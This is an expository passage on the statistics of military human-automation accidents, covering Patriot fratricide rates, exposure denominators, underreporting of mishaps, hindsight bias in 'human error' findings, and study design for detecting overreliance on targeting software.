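Hawley's 18% is the share of Patriot engagements in which the target was a friendly aircraft. An air commander deciding whether to send aircraft past the batteries needs the risk per flight, which was about 1 in 20,000 based on the Defense Science Board's count of 41,000 coalition flights. Neither figure measures how well the operators performed. To measure that, the Army would need to know how often Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft as a threat and the crew held fire. Neither Hawley nor the Board's public summary gives that number.

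Exposure, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, matters even more when investigators compare two ways of working. Suppose operators followed the machine's advice in 9,500 of 10,000 air-defence engagements, and in 80 of the 100 engagements that ended in accidents. The accident rate was then about 0.8% when they followed the advice and 4% when they did not, so the count of 80 does not establish that overreliance was the main danger.

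| Operator's response | Engagements | Accidents | Accidents per 100 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 9,500 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Overrode it | 500 | 20 | 4.0 |

Following the advice was about one fifth as risky as overriding it, although most accidents involved it.

Even so, these figures don't show that operators should override less. Operators tend to override when the situation is confusing, and confusing engagements are dangerous whether or not they override. Suppose 700 engagements were confusing, including all 500 in which operators overrode the advice. In the other 200, operators followed the advice and had 20 accidents, a rate of 10%, compared with 4% when they overrode it. The remaining 60 accidents happened in the 9,300 clear engagements. The totals in the table would be the same, but overriding would have been safer in the confusing engagements.

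Exposure logs need to record how difficult each engagement looked at the time, for example by counting contacts and missing IFF replies. If coders judge the difficulty afterwards, they will probably rate engagements that ended in accidents as harder than they had seemed.

The standard denominator for accident rates in military aviation is flight hours. GAO used it to compare Ospreys with other fleets and with their own past, and found that their rate of serious accidents in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was 36% to 88% above the average for the previous eight years, depending on the service. There were 18 accidents in those two years, a count with a 95% interval of about 11 to 28, so the smaller increase could easily be chance. Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure to some teaming failures. A drone may fly for 20 hours on autopilot and land once, so its landing errors should be counted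 per landing, and its mode confusions per mode change or transfer of control.

Investigators can also bias a comparison by leaving information out. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) cites an Air Force official who said that investigators may not record a pilot's recent flying hours if they don't think the hours matter. If investigators mostly record the hours when they suspect a lack of practice, the recorded cases will make lack of practice look more common than it is.

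### Events that never reach the file

Suppose 1,000 near misses happen every year and operators report 10% of them. If a campaign to encourage reporting raises that share to 20%, the number of reports doubles from 100 to 200 with no change in safety. If the number of near misses also fell by half, there would still be 100 reports, despite a large improvement in safety.

The best evidence on the completeness of US military safety records is old. A Pentagon working group searched the services' safety records for 2,273 hospital cases from 2004, covering the five leading types of injury. It found 539, or 24%, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Accident Reporting* (2010). For injuries that did not require a hospital stay, the figure was 2%.

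The share of hospital cases also varied by service, from 14.5% in the Army to 22.7% in the Navy and 52.7% in the Air Force. If all three had had the same number of injuries, the Air Force would have looked more than three times as dangerous as the Army.

These gaps don't measure how often people broke the reporting rules, because the medical files included injuries that nobody had to report as accidents, such as those from assaults or enemy action. The Inspector General did not work out how much of the gaps these injuries explained. Deliberate concealment seems an unlikely main cause, because inspectors questioned more than 30 service members about it and found no sign of commanders discouraging reports. But personnel at the bases they visited said they told a supervisor about an injury only if they missed work, and Army and Navy medical staff hesitated to share records because of privacy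 law.

Near misses with a targeting tool leave no hospital records to compare with operators' reports, but researchers could use system logs instead. Suppose operators report 60 near misses, and a separate review of the logs finds 50, including 15 that operators also reported. Operators reported 30% of the near misses found in the logs. If they reported the same share of all near misses, the total is about 200 (60 / 0.3). This estimate will be too low if conspicuous near misses are more likely both to be reported and to be found in the logs.

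A reported event can still lack information that researchers need. A human-factors expert told the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety that about seven in ten Class A reports cite at least one HFACS code, but only three in ten Class C reports do. The services had 5,281 Class C aviation mishaps from 2013 to 2018, so at that rate about 3,700 would have no code. Some had no human cause, and in others nobody filled in the field. Better coding could double the number of Class C mishaps counted as involving human factors, even if crews made no more mistakes than before.

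Narratives are sometimes missing even for the most serious accidents. When auditors requested narratives for 73 Class A accidents for GAO's *Military Vehicles* (2021), the Army could not supply 22 of them. Suppose driver inattention was the cause given in 20 of the 51 available narratives. The share among all 73 could then be anywhere from 27% to 58%, depending on the missing narratives.

Incident counts also depend on the rules for what is counted. In April 2025 an F/A-18 fell off the carrier Harry S. Truman as the ship evaded a Houthi missile. The Navy recorded it as a combat loss, not a mishap, but did count the jet that Gettysburg shot down, because the exemption for enemy action does not cover friendly fire. The damage threshold for a Class A mishap also rose from $2 million in 2018 to $2.5 million in 2020, which moved a $2.2 million accident to a lower class. Task & Purpose's *Navy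 and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that Class A aviation mishaps rose from eight in fiscal year 2024 to 14 in 2025. If each of those 22 mishaps had been equally likely to fall in either year, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of 14 or more falling in the second.

Public databases of AI incidents have a further bias because they depend on press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. If a database listed more American than Chinese military incidents, the difference would therefore be very weak evidence that American systems fail more often.

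### Hindsight and "human error"

The National Commission reports that historical records attribute 80% of aviation mishaps to human factors, meaning errors by aircrew or maintenance staff. The commission also reviewed Class A reports itself, and the three codes it found most often were for not following a procedure correctly, assessing risk inadequately and choosing the wrong action. An investigator applies any of these codes by comparing what the crew did with what it should have done, already knowing how the flight ended.

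Knowing how an event turned out changes how people judge it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events such as a 19th-century war and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

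Knowing the outcome can also bias professionals' judgments. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave anaesthetists pairs of case files that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to judge the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

Hindsight can also make a weak warning look strong. Suppose one shift in 1,000 ends in an accident, and a warning sign, such as a flickering track, appears before 90% of accidents but also on 5% of uneventful shifts. An investigator who reads only accident files will see the sign in nearly all of them and wonder how the crew could have ignored it. But in 1,000 shifts, the sign appears about 50 times without an accident and, on average, 0.9 times before one, so for the crew it was a false alarm about 98% of the time.

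One way to reduce the bias is to remove the outcome from each file and mix in files from uneventful shifts. If reviewers criticise crews from the incidents and the uneventful shifts equally often, the behaviour they object to is probably normal practice, and it is more useful to ask why the unit works that way.

A finding of human error can also hide a design fault. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of Patriot tests and assessments and found that problems with operators' performance had often been dismissed as isolated training issues to fix later, and that most were never fixed. The Army's testers treated soldiers' performance as part of the support for the system, not as part of how well the system worked, so a design that few soldiers could operate safely might still pass.

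Hawley's account also shows some hindsight. He describes the 2003 shootdowns as "almost inevitable", but up to 40 US Patriot units operated among 41,000 flights and shot down two aircraft. The test results he cites are stronger evidence because they predate the war.

A count of blameworthy acts is a poor measure of what causes accidents. For example, an officer can be at fault for ignoring a clear warning on a console that would confuse most officers. There are still good reasons to assign responsibility. The usual one is that somebody has to answer for a death. If every mistake is traced to a display, a training course and a budget, nobody may be held responsible, and operators may take less care. Commanders also have to decide whether an officer can be trusted with the same post again.

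A fair judgement depends on what the officer knew and could do at the time. By that standard, the case against Gettysburg's captain is stronger than the case against the Patriot director, who had only the missile's flight time to realise it was heading for a friendly aircraft. The standard also applies to engineers and officials who knew of a fault and left it in place.

### How to show a pattern

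Suppose researchers suspect that targeting officers approve more wrong labels when many targets are waiting. Five precautions would make a count of incidents much better evidence for this.

1. **Fix the case definition in advance.** For example, a case could be any approval of a wrong label when the officer could have opened evidence against it. A definition based on harm alone would mix different failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites two accidents with the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. The two main public databases also define incidents slightly differently, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, so researchers can't simply add their counts together.
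2. **Log exposure.** The log should cover every recommendation, including the correct and uneventful ones, with the length of the queue at that moment.
3. **Use two independent coders.** They should not know the queue length or whether a strike caused harm, and the researchers should publish how often they agreed.
4. **Find a comparison group.** The same officers on quieter shifts would be a good one, provided the targets were equally difficult. Without such a group, a change in the rules can look like an effect of the software, as it might in the Somalia data.
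5. **Test the pattern on later incidents.** A search through 100 unrelated HFACS codes will produce about five "significant" results by chance at the usual 5% level. A real pattern should reappear in incidents that played no part in suggesting it.

New material for the fifth step may become available. A provision attached to the 2026 defence act calls for the Pentagon to give a Senate committee summaries of nearly three years of internal safety investigations, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025). Outside researchers could use the summaries only if the committee released them, and the summaries may omit the details of how operators and machines interacted.

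The test also needs enough cases. If officers miss 20% of wrong labels under pressure and 10% otherwise, researchers would need about 200 wrong labels in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, that would take 20,000 recommendations in total. A large targeting operation could produce that many in weeks, but Patriot units that fire 11 times in a war produce far too few, so the evidence about them has to come mostly from exercises and simulators.

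A Pentagon instruction already directs the services to collect some of the necessary data by analysing flight recordings, gathering voluntary reports, placing observers on routine flights and studying simulator sessions, but the National Commission found in 2020 that the Pentagon was not enforcing it. The Osprey audit found that the services did not proactively share hazard and accident reports with one another's units, and GAO still listed its recommendation on this as open in July 2026.

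### Old rates and new software

A failure rate describes a particular version of a system, used by particular crews under particular conditions. A cell that handles 5,000 recommendations a month needs four months to collect the 20,000 in the example above. If the supplier changes the model every two months, the resulting rate will combine data from at least two models and may not be accurate for any of them.

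How much an update changes depends on the software. Engineers who change one rule in rule-based automation can often identify which cases it affects, although changes can interact unexpectedly. Retraining an image classifier can change its answers on images unrelated to the reason for the update. Replacing one language model with another may change nearly everything about the errors, even if the product's name and screen stay the same.

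Besides logging the version in use, a unit should therefore rerun a saved set of old cases after every update. If 1,000 cases all give the same result as before, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of similar cases could still come out differently. The test also can't show how the new version will handle a vehicle or landscape missing from those cases.

Operators change more slowly than their software. An officer who learned to trust one version may check the next one just as little, even though its errors occur in different situations. Lessons about people and organisations may therefore stay useful longer than incident rates. The 2006 tests of new Patriot software suggest this, because familiar problems returned.
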